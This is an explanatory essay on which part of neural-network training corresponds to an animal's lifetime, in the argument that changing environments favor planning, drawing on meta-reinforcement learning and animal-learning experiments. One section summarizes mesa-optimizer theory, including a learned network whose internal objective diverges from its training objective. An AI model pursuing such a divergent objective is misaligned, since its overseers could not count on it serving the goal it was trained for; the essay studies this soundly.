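# Whether an animal lifetime corresponds to a training episode, a context window or a training run

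## The argument from changing environments to planning, and the parts of a training process

One explanation of why some animals plan is that their surroundings change too quickly for anything simpler to work. Fixed responses and habits serve an animal badly when the conditions they suit are gone, but it may still cope if it can work out what its actions will lead to. Some writers on artificial intelligence extend this explanation to neural networks, and expect networks trained in varied conditions to develop planners too. This argument compares an animal's life to some part of a network's training, and it is far from obvious which part.

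A habit is an action that an animal repeats in a given situation because it brought a reward there before. Planning is choosing an action by working out its consequences with an internal model of the world. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, habits correspond to "model-free" learning and planning to "model-based" learning. The difference shows when a path in a maze is blocked, and *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) works through such a case in a simulated grid. A learner that relies on habits has stored a value for each turn along the old route. Once the route is blocked, those values are useless, and the learner has to acquire new ones by trial and error. A planner changes only the entry for the blocked path in its model and computes a detour from what it already knows.

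This flexibility takes a lot of computation. The number of action sequences to compare grows exponentially with how far ahead the planner looks (*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, 2023). With four possible moves at each step, looking fourteen steps ahead means comparing about 268 million sequences, so real planners compare only some of them. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020), the simulated prey had enough computation to look about six moves ahead, although safety was at least fourteen moves away. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes planning and habit in animals as the ends of what is likely a spectrum.

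The broadest version of the biological idea is the "environmental complexity thesis" of Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Naturalism and teleology*: the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency*, comes closer to planning. No organism can be born ready for every contingency, so some organisms evolved to pursue goals and to decide for themselves how to reach them in the situation at hand. As an argument about planning in particular, the reasoning goes like this:

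1. The best action for an animal depends on conditions around it, and those conditions change.
2. Selection alters inherited responses only over generations. Where conditions change faster than selection can follow, inherited responses fail.
3. An animal can form new habits within its life, but only by trying actions and collecting rewards, usually many times. Where conditions change faster than the animal can relearn, habits fail too.
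4. An animal that plans needs only to correct its model, and can then choose well without a new round of trial and error.
5. So where conditions change faster than habits can follow, selection favors animals that plan.

Premises 2 and 3 have some support from simulations. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) reports that learning evolves less readily where conditions stay nearly constant. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* (Leimar, Dall and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent change can select against habits. The step to 5 is weaker. It assumes that planning brings a net benefit and that the animal can model the change in question, and it ignores the possibility that some faster kind of trial-and-error learning would do just as well. In Mugan and MacIver's simulations, prey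 that planned outlived prey that relied on habits only in patchy terrain with a moderate amount of cover.

The argument also depends on the notion of a lifetime, the span over which one individual acts and learns, after which only what is inherited remains. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (2007) sets out the standard division, in which learning happens within a lifetime and genetic change happens across lifetimes. Genetic change is then the slow process that shapes the learner (an "outer loop"), and learning is the faster process that the learner carries out (an "inner loop"). In the simulations in *How learning can change the course of evolution* (2019), when the environment changes too fast for evolution to keep up, learning adjusts behavior while selection makes the learning more efficient.

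The argument extends to neural networks by putting training in the place of natural selection, since training is also a slow process that shapes a system according to how well it performs. If the tasks vary so much that no fixed set of responses works well on all of them, training should favor networks that plan, for the same reason that selection favored animals that plan. Whether the argument holds depends on what happens during training and on which part of training corresponds to an animal's lifetime.

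### A network that learns to run mazes

A simple example is a program that steers a simulated mouse through grid mazes toward a piece of cheese. At each step, the program takes in the walls around the mouse and returns a move (up, down, left or right). It chooses the move using a neural network with, say, 10,000 numbers called weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are the activations. They are temporary, but in a network with memory some of them feed into the next step, so the network can keep track of which corridors it has found to be dead ends.

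One attempt at a maze is an episode. It ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or has made 100 moves. The program then puts the mouse back at a starting point, perhaps in a different maze, and wipes the activations but leaves the weights unchanged.

What changes the weights is gradient descent. After every 50 episodes, the training program estimates for each weight how a slight increase would affect the loss, a number that is high when the mouse does badly. It then shifts all 10,000 weights at once, each by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss:

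new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. One such shift of the weights is called an update. Over 20,000 updates the mouse completes a million episodes. The whole sequence, from random initial weights to finished network, is the training run. The same network is trained throughout, with each update starting from the weights the previous one left. No copy of it dies, and no offspring starts over from an inherited blueprint.

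The network can therefore get better at mazes in two ways. If the cheese is always on the left, many small updates will build a preference for left turns into the weights, which is called in-weight learning. If the cheese is on the left in some mazes and on the right in others, a network with memory can try the left, find nothing, and go right within one episode, without any change to its weights. Adapting through activations is called in-context learning, a term from language models.

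A language model, which is a network trained to predict text, could run the mazes by reading a transcript of the mouse's moves and their results, then writing the next move. Its context window is the text it can use at once without any change to its weights. If each attempt takes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments such models process), a window of 100,000 tokens holds 100 attempts, and what happened in the first can still affect a move in the last.

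### Mesa-optimizers and the comparison with evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that does its own searching. They use the word "optimizer" only for a system that internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, which searches through possible weights, and planning algorithms are both optimizers in this sense. Their example of something that is not an optimizer is a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle but does not search for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. An ordinary image classifier is generally not an optimizer either.

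When training (the "base optimizer") produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below". A maze network is a mesa-optimizer if it compares routes internally and takes the one it predicts will end at the cheese, but not if it has simply stored "left at the first fork". Since the definition concerns internal structure, two networks could run the same mazes equally well even if only one is a mesa-optimizer. The topic matters for AI safety because the internal objective may differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent that has learned to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may actually be seeking red things.

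Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and it scores organisms roughly by their reproductive success. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out responses that selection has already tuned, whereas human brains search for ways to reach goals of their own, and people sometimes decide against having children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also note that selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and that this bottleneck favors compact designs. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets the weights directly.

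Their actual argument for mesa-optimizers in varied environments is a small model. Suppose an environment consists of *N* different instances, each of which calls for a completely distinct policy. Training has a total of *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can spend them on tuning responses, but then it must divide them among all *N* instances. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a network that does *x* bits of searching by itself, and that network can direct all *x* bits at whichever instance it is facing. The optimization that reaches each instance is then

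(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training settles on the *x* that makes this largest. If *f* is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the best *x* is where the slope of *f* equals *N*: one more bit of search is worth up to *N* bits of training effort. Take *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², figures chosen only for illustration. With 10 instances, the best network does 5 bits of search and each instance receives 1,002.5 bits, hardly more than the 1,000 it would get from tuning alone. With 100 instances the best network does 50 bits of search, and each instance gets 125 bits where tuning alone would give 100.

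The model resembles the biological argument, but it has no terms for speeds or lifetimes. *N* counts the different situations, and the formula is the same whether they all occur within one life or each occurs in a separate life. Hubinger and colleagues concede in another footnote that *N* is "somewhat vague", because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels, and they suggest varying the diversity at one level while holding the others fixed. To apply the biological argument to training, one has to choose a level, and a large part of that choice is deciding what counts as a life.

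Several of their other considerations do not involve change. Developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favors tuned responses over search. Simple tasks like tic-tac-toe need no search. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never produce a planner if a partial planner scores no better than none. Memory favors search, because it gives a network time to build on intermediate results. A preference for simple solutions also favors search. If a single maze is long enough, a general procedure for solving mazes takes less space to describe than the list of turns, so training that favors short descriptions could produce a maze solver even though the maze never changed. Finding a planner inside a trained network would therefore not show that changing conditions had produced it. Hubinger and colleagues describe their work as speculative.

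### Three candidates for a lifetime

AI developers do not have a settled mapping either. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, placed training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between long-term and short-term human learning. On that view, the stages of a language model need not line up with the stages of an animal's life. Anyone using the biological argument still has to pick a counterpart to an animal's lifetime, and there are three main candidates.

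The first candidate for a lifetime is the episode. The mouse acts and stores information in its activations, which it loses when the episode ends. The weights carry over to the next episode, much as genes carry over to the next generation. On this reading, the weight updates play the role of natural selection.

For language models, the natural counterpart to an animal lifetime is a context window. The model starts with fixed weights, learns from what the window contains, and loses what it learned when the window is cleared, unless someone stores it elsewhere or trains the model on it. One window can include many attempts at a task, so a lifetime in this sense may be much longer than an episode.

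The third candidate is the whole training run. Here the network is one individual that starts with random weights and learns from experience until training stops. The updates are its learning rather than its evolution, so the counterpart of selection would have to lie outside the run, for example in developers' choices about which designs to train again.

Suppose the cheese moves to a new corner only after every 50 episodes. If a life is one episode, the cheese moves only between lives and no mouse ever sees it move, but if a life is a window of 100 episodes or the whole training run, the cheese moves during the mouse's life.

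## Deciding what the argument needs a lifetime to do

Whether the cheese moves within a mouse's life or between lives affects what training should produce, because biologists do not expect every kind of change to favor learning, let alone planning. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, note that change can select for or against learning. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, compared theoretical models and found that "change" can mean very different things in different models, even though theorists agree that its timescale and predictability are crucial. Anyone looking for the counterpart of a lifetime in training therefore has to settle first which change the argument is about.

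### Change between lives and change within a life

The behavioral ecologist David Stephens published an influential model of this in 1991. It separates how well one generation's conditions predict the next generation's from how well conditions early in a life predict later ones. Bergman and Feldman (1994) summarize the result in *On the Evolution of Learning*, writing that learning has its evolutionary advantage where events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

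An example with invented numbers shows why both halves of that condition are needed. An animal chooses between berries and roots ten times in its life. Each time, one food is nourishing and the other is worthless, and the animal can tell which after eating. A coin toss at birth decides which food is nourishing at the start. An animal with an inherited taste for berries gets 5 good meals on average. A learner guesses the first time and then eats whichever food was nourishing last time. If the nourishing food stays the same for life, the learner gets 9.5 good meals on average, 0.5 from its guess and 9 from the remaining choices.

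If berries are nourishing in every generation, the result reverses. Selection produces animals that are born preferring berries, and they get all 10 meals. The learner still gets 9.5, because it has to use its first choice to find out which food is nourishing. It also has to grow and feed the tissue it learns with.

Now let the foods switch within a life. If *p* is the probability that the food that was nourishing last time is nourishing again, the learner can expect

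0.5 + 9*p*

good meals. That is 8.6 when *p* is 0.9, and 6.8 when *p* is 0.7. When *p* is 0.5, it is 5, the same as for the animal with the inherited taste, because the last meal no longer carries any information about the next. If the ability to learn costs as much as one meal, learning pays only when *p* is above about 0.61. Very rapid change within a life removes the benefit of learning because whatever the animal learned is out of date by the time it can act on it.

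Rapid change reduces the number of good meals only when it makes conditions unpredictable. If *p* is 0, the two foods alternate, and an animal that switches every time gets 9.5 good meals again. "Regular" in Bergman and Feldman's summary is therefore a looser requirement than "constant".

### Selection experiments with flies and digital organisms

Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) tested this kind of theory in fruit flies in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, a doctoral dissertation that Stephens supervised. The dissertation used experimental evolution, in which populations of flies were bred for many generations under patterns of change that the experimenter controlled. The first experiment varied the fixity of the best action, meaning how consistently the same action was the right one, and the reliability of experience, meaning how well a fly's experience indicated the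 right action.

A fly that always takes the same action is right with probability *f*, the fraction of the time that action is best. A fly that follows its experience is right with probability *r*, the fraction of the time experience points to the best action. Elementary decision theory therefore predicts that, leaving aside any drawbacks of learning itself, learning should evolve where *r* is greater than *f*. If experience is right 90 percent of the time, a fly should follow it when *f* is 0.5 but ignore it when *f* is 0.95. Dunlap-Lehtilä found that, after 30 generations, the interaction of reliability (*r*) and fixity (*f*) determined where learning evolved and where non-learning evolved.

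The second experiment tested whether selection could also shape what flies learn about. It varied the reliability of odors and of colors in every combination over 40 generations. Flies from environments with reliable odors evolved to learn better about odors than about colors, and flies from environments with reliable colors did the opposite.

These experiments are the best direct evidence for the first half of the biological argument because they put real animals under controlled selection. But fruit flies could learn before the experiments began, so selection only had to strengthen, weaken or redirect an existing ability. The experiments also compared learning with unlearned preference and did not look for planning. The line between learned and innate may also be too sharp. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, object that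 sorting behavior into one or the other ignores how the two may affect each other's evolution.

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues studied how learning begins in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2020). They used digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with random mutations and compete for space in a population of at most 3,600. The ancestor could only reproduce. Each organism started its life at the beginning of one of four winding trails of nutrients, and the more of the trail it covered without stepping off, the faster its offspring ran and reproduced. At every bend, a number in the nutrient signaled a left or a right turn. The system met Stephens's condition by drawing new numbers for each organism at birth and keeping them fixed for its life. No genome could store what the numbers meant, so an organism had to work it out during its life, which it could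 do from a single wrong turn.

Learning evolved, but not often. In the three environments where the trails began with a predictable pattern, 54 of 150 populations ended with organisms that could complete the trail. In 11 of the 54, the organisms learned the signals early in life and used them for the rest of the trail. Most of these learners depended on the particular way that trails began in their own environment. Those in only two populations could learn on any trail, by storing the number that had led them into their first wrong turn. In 42 of the 54, the organisms used a strategy that Pontes and colleagues call error recovery. They turned the same way at every bend, stepped back and tried the other way if that led off the trail, and remembered nothing. The last population mixed error recovery with a memorized start. Learners typically scored 97 to 99 percent of the maximum. Organisms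 that used error recovery typically scored 78 to 84 percent, which was good enough that most lineages never evolved learning.

In a fourth environment, the trails had unpredictable beginnings, and none of the 50 populations produced an organism that could get past the first turn. Pontes and colleagues conclude that for learning to evolve, some conditions must stay stable across generations, so that simple reflexes can evolve first and provide the parts for learning. The argument from changing environments tends to leave out this need for stability.

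In another experiment, Pontes and colleagues introduced change within a life by swapping the meanings of the left and right signals about 85 percent of the way along the trail. Only 18 of 900 populations evolved any ability to relearn after a swap. In 10 of these, the organisms could cope with any number of swaps, although their ancestors had met only one per life. None of the 200 populations in the earlier experiment, which had no swaps, had evolved this ability. Organisms that could learn only once scored 87 to 92 percent on trails with a swap, compared with 95 to 97 percent for those that could relearn. Change between lives was therefore enough for learning to evolve, but relearning evolved only when the signals changed within a life.

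Plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different traits in different conditions, can evolve even when no individual sees its environment change. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* describes simulations in which the environment changed every generation, so each individual lived in only one environment while its lineage met different ones. Plasticity was enough of a disadvantage that selection within any single environment worked against it. It evolved anyway, and the populations came to fit both their current environment and past ones. If the comparison with training holds, a neural network could likewise become adaptable without meeting a change within one "life".

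### When planning pays better than habit

None of the digital organisms planned, as far as their behavior shows. An organism that could relearn acted on a stored association until that association failed, then replaced it. Stephens's model and the experiments explain why animals learn, but the argument also needs conditions in which planning does better than habit.

*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes what planning requires in a task where a rat chooses between two ports. Each choice leads to one of two outcomes, usually with probability 0.8 for the common outcome and 0.2 for the other, and either outcome may bring a reward. A planner stores separate estimates of how likely each choice is to lead to each outcome (the transitions) and how likely each outcome is to bring a reward. It multiplies the two to find each choice's value,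 whereas a habit learner stores only one number per choice.

A habit learner and a planner respond differently to an unusual event. Suppose the left choice leads to outcome A 80% of the time and to outcome B otherwise, the right choice does the reverse, and all reward estimates start at 0.5. The rat chooses left, lands on B and gets a reward. A habit learner raises its value for left and chooses left again. A planner raises its estimate for B, say to 0.75. Left is now worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, and right is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70, so the planner switches to right after a single reward, even though it got that reward by choosing left.

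Planning helps when rewards change and transitions stay the same, but if the transitions change instead, the planner's model becomes a liability. If the rewards stay where they were but left now usually leads to B and right to A, a planner with the old transitions will systematically choose the wrong side until it notices the swap, however accurate its reward estimates are. Each surprising transition is four times as likely if a swap has happened as if it has not. A planner that initially thought a swap 50 times less likely than no swap would therefore need to see three more surprising transitions than ordinary ones before it changed its mind (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). A habit learner has no transition model to correct, and gradually abandons its usual choice because that choice now brings less reward.

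Planning has an advantage when a single observation can correct many choices at once, whether the change is in rewards or transitions. The blocked path in the detour example is also a change in transitions, and the planner did far better there, so changing transitions don't necessarily favor habit.

This can be put as a rough formula. Suppose each change in conditions makes *k* habits wrong, and an animal needs *m* tries to relearn each one, while a planner needs *d* tries to correct its model. If conditions change every *T* tries, and *T* is long enough for the habits to recover, planning saves a fraction

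(*km* − *d*) / *T*

of all tries. With 12 habits to relearn, 5 tries for each and 2 tries to correct the model, planning saves 58 tries per change. If conditions change every 10,000 tries, that is about 0.6 percent, which the cost of planning could easily cancel out. If they change every 100 tries, it is 58 percent. If they change every 2 tries, the planner is no better off than anyone else, because its model is always out of date. Planning, too, needs some regularity. Bergman and Feldman make the same point about any learner that builds a representation of its environment and uses it to predict what comes next.

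Constant change may leave a planner with little to gain if the changes are small. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* simulates a well-known two-step choice task in which the probability of each reward drifts at random by about 0.025 per trial, staying between 0.25 and 0.75, over 201 trials. At that rate, a probability typically moves by only about 0.08 in ten trials, slowly enough for habits to partly keep up. If two outcomes drifted this way and the transitions were those of the rat task, an animal that always knew both reward probabilities and chose the better side would be rewarded on about 55 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for an animal that chose at random. Even perfect knowledge would therefore earn only about ten extra rewards in 201 trials, and the advantage of planning over habit can be no larger than that.

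The value of planning depends on the surroundings, as it does for Mugan and MacIver's prey. Predicting that a creature or network will plan therefore requires knowing not only that its world varies, but also how much a correct forecast is worth there and how often there is a chance to use one.

The argument can now take two forms. In the first, which the five premises set out, conditions change during a life, too quickly for habits to keep up but slowly enough for a planner to correct its model. In the second, conditions stay the same for a whole life but differ from one life to the next, and a life is too short for habits to form. If a habit takes five tries, an animal that passes each place only twice will never form one, though it might still find its way by planning if it inherits the ability to build a model from a quick look around. Both forms depend on where a life begins and ends.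 Moving that boundary can turn change within a life into change between lives, or make a life long enough for habits to form.

### Four tests for a candidate lifetime

A part of training can stand in for a lifetime only if it plays the same role in this argument, which gives four tests.

**What does the end of a lifetime erase?** In the food example, every learner starts with a guess because it doesn't inherit what its parents learned. Suppose offspring remembered their parents' meals, and the nourishing food changed only once in a hundred generations. Hardly any animal would then have to find the nourishing food for itself, and the lineage would behave like one very old animal. Similarly, if what a network has learned about its current conditions survives the end of an episode or a context window, that episode or window is more like a day in an animal's life than a whole lifetime.

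Something has to outlast the individual and shape the next one, or the outer loop would have nothing to improve. It also has to be able to hold an ability to learn without holding everything an individual learned. In the digital organisms, the genome could carry an instruction to store the signal that led to a wrong turn, but the stored number was lost at death. If what is inherited can also hold the right responses to particular conditions, as weights can, the outer loop may store those responses instead of an ability to learn them.

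**How often does the outer loop act, compared with the length of the unit?** If the outer loop changes the individual several times before the unit ends, the unit is not a lifetime relative to that loop. The loop's timing relative to changes in the environment matters just as much. In the maze example, each update uses a batch of 50 episodes, so if the cheese moves every 50 episodes, there is only one update between moves. If it moves every 50,000 episodes, there are 1,000 updates, which may be enough to build a preference for one corner into the weights and to replace it after each move. A network could then do well without learning anything within an episode. If the cheese appears in all four corners over the course of every batch, a preference for one corner won't be enough, however long training lasts.

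**Is the unit long enough for learning to be worthwhile?** In the food example with *p* at 0.9, a learner gains 0.4 of a meal on every choice after the first. If the ability to learn requires 2 extra meals in total, a life has to contain more than 6 choices for learning to be worthwhile. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found a threshold of this kind in trained networks. An animal also gives up whatever else it could have been doing while it was learning, which Dunlap and Stephens call opportunity costs. The calculation is harder for planning, because the animal has to acquire a model and then spend time using it, and the benefits must make up for both before its life ends.

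A candidate that fails one of these tests could still produce a planner, because Hubinger and colleagues' other considerations, such as a preference for compact solutions, would still apply. But the comparison with animals would give no reason to expect a planner.

Researchers have built experiments on some of these pairings. For example, *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) treats weights as the counterpart of genes and a language model's use of its prompt as the counterpart of adaptation within a lifetime. The table below applies the tests to all three candidates, with figures from the maze example. "Open" marks a cell where the answer depends on the training setup or the comparison itself is disputed.

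| Test | Episode | Context window | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does its end erase? | The activations, unless the designer lets memory continue into the next episode | The activations, but not any notes that someone has saved elsewhere | Open. Developers keep the finished weights and put them to use |
| What carries over? | The weights | The weights | Open. Code, data and design choices do, and so do the weights if the next run starts from them |
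| How often does the outer loop act? | Once every 50 episodes | Once per group of windows during training, and never afterward | Open. At most once per run, if developers' choices between runs count as an outer loop |
| Is it long enough for learning to repay its cost? | Open. One attempt of up to 100 moves may end before the mouse can use what it has found out | Open. A window may hold 100 attempts at a maze, or one short document | For habits, yes: a run contains a million episodes. For planning, open |

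## Counting a training episode as the lifetime

If an episode is a lifetime, a network has to do all its lifetime learning in its activations. In 2016, two research groups showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce networks that learn this way. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, called the method deep meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, and suggested it as an account of learning in the brain. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, described it as using a "slow" reinforcement-learning algorithm (the outer loop) to learn a "fast" one (the inner loop), which runs in the activations.

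### Training a network to learn within an episode

Both groups used recurrent networks, a common type of network with memory. The procedure of Wang and colleagues goes like this:

1. The program draws a task at random from a family of related tasks and resets the network's activations.
2. At every step, the network receives its own last action and the reward that followed, along with anything it can observe. It then chooses its next action.
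3. When the episode ends, the program resets the activations and draws a new task.
4. Throughout training, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network collects more reward.
5. After training, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks. Any improvement in the course of a test episode must then come from the activations.

Their simplest task was a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The program drew new probabilities for each episode and kept them fixed for 100 pulls. Either lever was equally likely to be the better one, so a fixed preference for one was useless. After 20,000 episodes, the best networks earned more reward than two standard algorithms for such problems, but less than the Gittins index, a method proven optimal. When Wang and colleagues withheld the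 reward input, performance fell to chance.

The conditions in that task changed between episodes but stayed fixed within each one, as in Stephens's model. In another task, the payout probabilities shifted during the 100 pulls, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and only the rewards indicated which kind of episode it was. The trained network gave recent rewards more weight in the fast-changing episodes, and it did better than a simple learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. This matters for the step from change to planning because conditions shifted within a "life", as the argument requires, and a trial-and-error learner that could adjust its learning rate coped well with them.

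A network's behavior within an episode also depends on the tasks it trained on. Some networks trained only on two-lever machines whose payout probabilities added up to 1, so pulling either lever gave information about both. They did about as well as the Gittins index on such machines, but the training hurt their performance on machines with independent levers. Selection had a similar effect on Dunlap-Lehtilä's flies, which evolved to learn best about whichever cue had been reliable.

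In a third task, the length of the episode determines what is worth learning. The network chose among eleven levers. Nine gave a reward of 1, one valuable lever gave 5, and one informative lever gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which lever was the valuable one. Which lever was valuable changed between episodes, but the informative lever was always the same. In episodes of five pulls, the trained network pulled the informative lever once and then the valuable lever four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other levers until it found the valuable one would have averaged 11. In an episode of one pull, the informative lever would be a bad choice, because it gives 0.55 on average and a random choice among the other ten gives 1.4.

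### How long a life must be for learning to pay

Lange and Sprekeler studied the length of life using meta-RL on a two-armed bandit. They called the number of pulls in an episode, *T*, the agent's lifetime. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm's payoffs vary around an average, μ, and the more they vary, the more pulls it takes to estimate μ. The program draws a new μ for each life from a normal distribution with mean −1, and μ stays the same throughout that life. The standard deviation of this distribution measures how much lives differ from one another.

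The best strategy in their analysis is to pull the risky lever *n* times, estimate μ, and then stay with whichever lever looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is the *n* that maximizes

−*n* + E[(*T* − *n*) × μ × *p*(μ̂ > 0)]

The first term is the average loss from exploring, which is 1 per pull. In the second term, *T* − *n* is the number of pulls left, μ̂ is the estimate, and *p*(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that the estimate is positive, in which case the agent stays with the risky lever. E is the average over all the lives an agent might have.

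The calculation is easy to do by hand if single payoffs do not vary, because one pull then reveals μ exactly. The agent stays with the risky lever if μ is positive and otherwise takes the safe one, so each later pull is worth the larger of μ and 0. One exploratory pull changes the expected total by

−1 + (*T* − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)]

For a standard deviation σ, the average of max(μ, 0) is σφ(1/σ) − (1 − Φ(1/σ)), where φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. With σ = 1 this is 0.2420 − 0.1587 = 0.0833, so exploring is worthwhile when *T* − 1 is greater than 1/0.0833, which is just over 12. The shortest such life is 14 pulls. With σ = 0.5 the average is 0.00425, and the shortest such life is 237 pulls.

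| Standard deviation of μ between lives | Standard deviation of single payoffs | Lives in which the risky lever is better | Shortest life in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 31% | 4 pulls |
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 14 pulls |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 41 pulls |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.3% | 237 pulls |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 makes the necessary life about 17 times longer, because the risky lever is less often the better one and, when it is better, the margin is smaller (0.19 on average instead of 0.53). Varying payoffs also lengthen the necessary life, because the payoff from a single pull may now be misleading. In the third row, the first payoff has to exceed 1 for the estimate of μ to become positive.

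An agent with a life of ten pulls should therefore ignore the risky lever even when σ is 1, although using it would have been better in about one life in six. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that, in general, fixed behavior is best both where conditions hardly vary from life to life and where they do vary but the agent could not find out in time to benefit. The argument from changing environments usually covers only the first case.

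To find out whether training produces the same strategies, they trained 400 networks on a grid of values for the two standard deviations. They tested each network on machines whose risky lever had an average of exactly −1, so that every pull of it counted as exploration. Much as the formula predicts, some networks explored and then settled on a lever, while others took the safe lever throughout and never learned anything. With longer lifetimes, networks explored over more of the grid.

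Training did not always find the better strategy, however. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, on a task close to the boundary but on the side where learning is optimal. Many explored, by widely varying amounts, but others never touched the risky lever. Near the boundary, the two strategies yield almost the same reward, and a network that has settled on one would have to get worse before it could reach the other. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies. If a lifetime is long enough to make learning optimal, a trained network will therefore probably learn when the advantage is large, but it may not when the advantage is small.

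A long life can also make training harder. When Duan and colleagues gave their networks bandits with 50 levers and 500 pulls, the networks earned 439 on average, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. With 100 pulls, the two were nearly equal. A network with the same design matched the Gittins index after being trained to imitate it, so the design could hold a good enough learning procedure, but reinforcement in the outer loop had failed to find one.

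Lange and Sprekeler found a similar dependence on lifetime in a small maze, where each life again held a fixed number of steps. The maze contained a small reward that was always in the same place, a medium one in any of 5 places and a large one in any of 11. The rewards stayed in place for the whole life, and each time the agent found one, the program returned the agent to the start. Agents with short lives walked straight to the small reward again and again. As lives got longer, agents began to search for the medium reward, and then for the large one. Agents did worse when tested with a longer or shorter lifetime than the one they had trained with, and the drop in performance grew with the difference.

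In all these experiments, conditions stayed the same for a whole life. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that if conditions changed during a life, the time over which they stay similar would matter in the way that *T* does here. In the hand calculation with σ = 1, if the risky lever received a new μ every 10 pulls, an agent that lived for 100 pulls should never explore, because whatever it learned would be obsolete after 9 more pulls.

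### Lifetimes that contain several episodes

The word "episode" is not a reliable guide to where a lifetime ends, because the two founding papers of meta-RL use it differently. Wang and colleagues call a series of 100 pulls on a slot machine one episode, while Duan and colleagues call each pull an episode and the whole series on one machine a "trial". The networks in both papers face almost the same problem and keep their memory for the whole series.

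The difference matters in the mazes that Duan and colleagues used. Each trial consisted of two episodes of up to 250 steps in the same maze, with the same target location. The network began the second episode back at the start but kept its activations, which the program reset only after the trial. Training maximized the reward for the whole trial, so it could favor a network that explored the maze in the first episode and used that knowledge in the second. In small mazes, successful routes took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. Duan and colleagues then let the trained network continue for three more episodes, beyond the two used in training, and the routes got no shorter (43 to 44 steps).

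This network's lifetime was two episodes long. An observer who took one episode for the lifetime would wrongly conclude that the network had no use for remembering where the target was, since the episode ends as soon as the network reaches it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, describes the timing in the same way, with the weights changing only once every *K* episodes on a task while the activations adapt throughout.

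Mistaking an episode for the lifetime can reverse a prediction. Suppose a designer divides the slot-machine task with σ = 1 into episodes of 10 pulls, but the network keeps its memory and the machine keeps the same payoffs for eight episodes, or 80 pulls. For a life of 10 pulls, one exploratory pull changes the expected total by −1 + 9 × 0.0833 = −0.25, so the network should not explore. For a life of 80 pulls, the change is −1 + 79 × 0.0833 = 5.58, so it should.

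Specialists define the lifetime separately from the episode. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use "lifetime" for the inner loop's whole interaction with one task, which may consist of many episodes. They also show that the entire lifetime can be described as a single episode of a larger problem, in which the agent has to infer which task it faces. The number of episodes in a lifetime therefore depends partly on how someone formulates the problem, but the formulation doesn't change when the program wipes the memory.

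In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021), an agent's "life cycle" was eight attempts at one maze, each lasting up to 200 steps. The outer loop was an evolution strategy, which tries many variants in each generation and moves toward the fitter ones, so it was closer to natural selection than gradient descent is. In the best agents, the connections between neurons started at random values in each life and changed during it according to inherited rules. This design had about 1,300 inherited numbers and about 5,000 that changed during life. The agent therefore stored part of what it acquired in its connections, which would be inherited in an ordinary network.

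The same study shows that an agent's memory can reach its limit before its lifetime ends. Recurrent networks that stored everything in their activations typically stopped improving at about the third attempt. Agents with changeable connections started out worse but kept improving, and in the largest mazes the best of them were still improving at the eighth attempt. For this argument, a recurrent network given eight attempts may have had little more useful lifetime than one given three.

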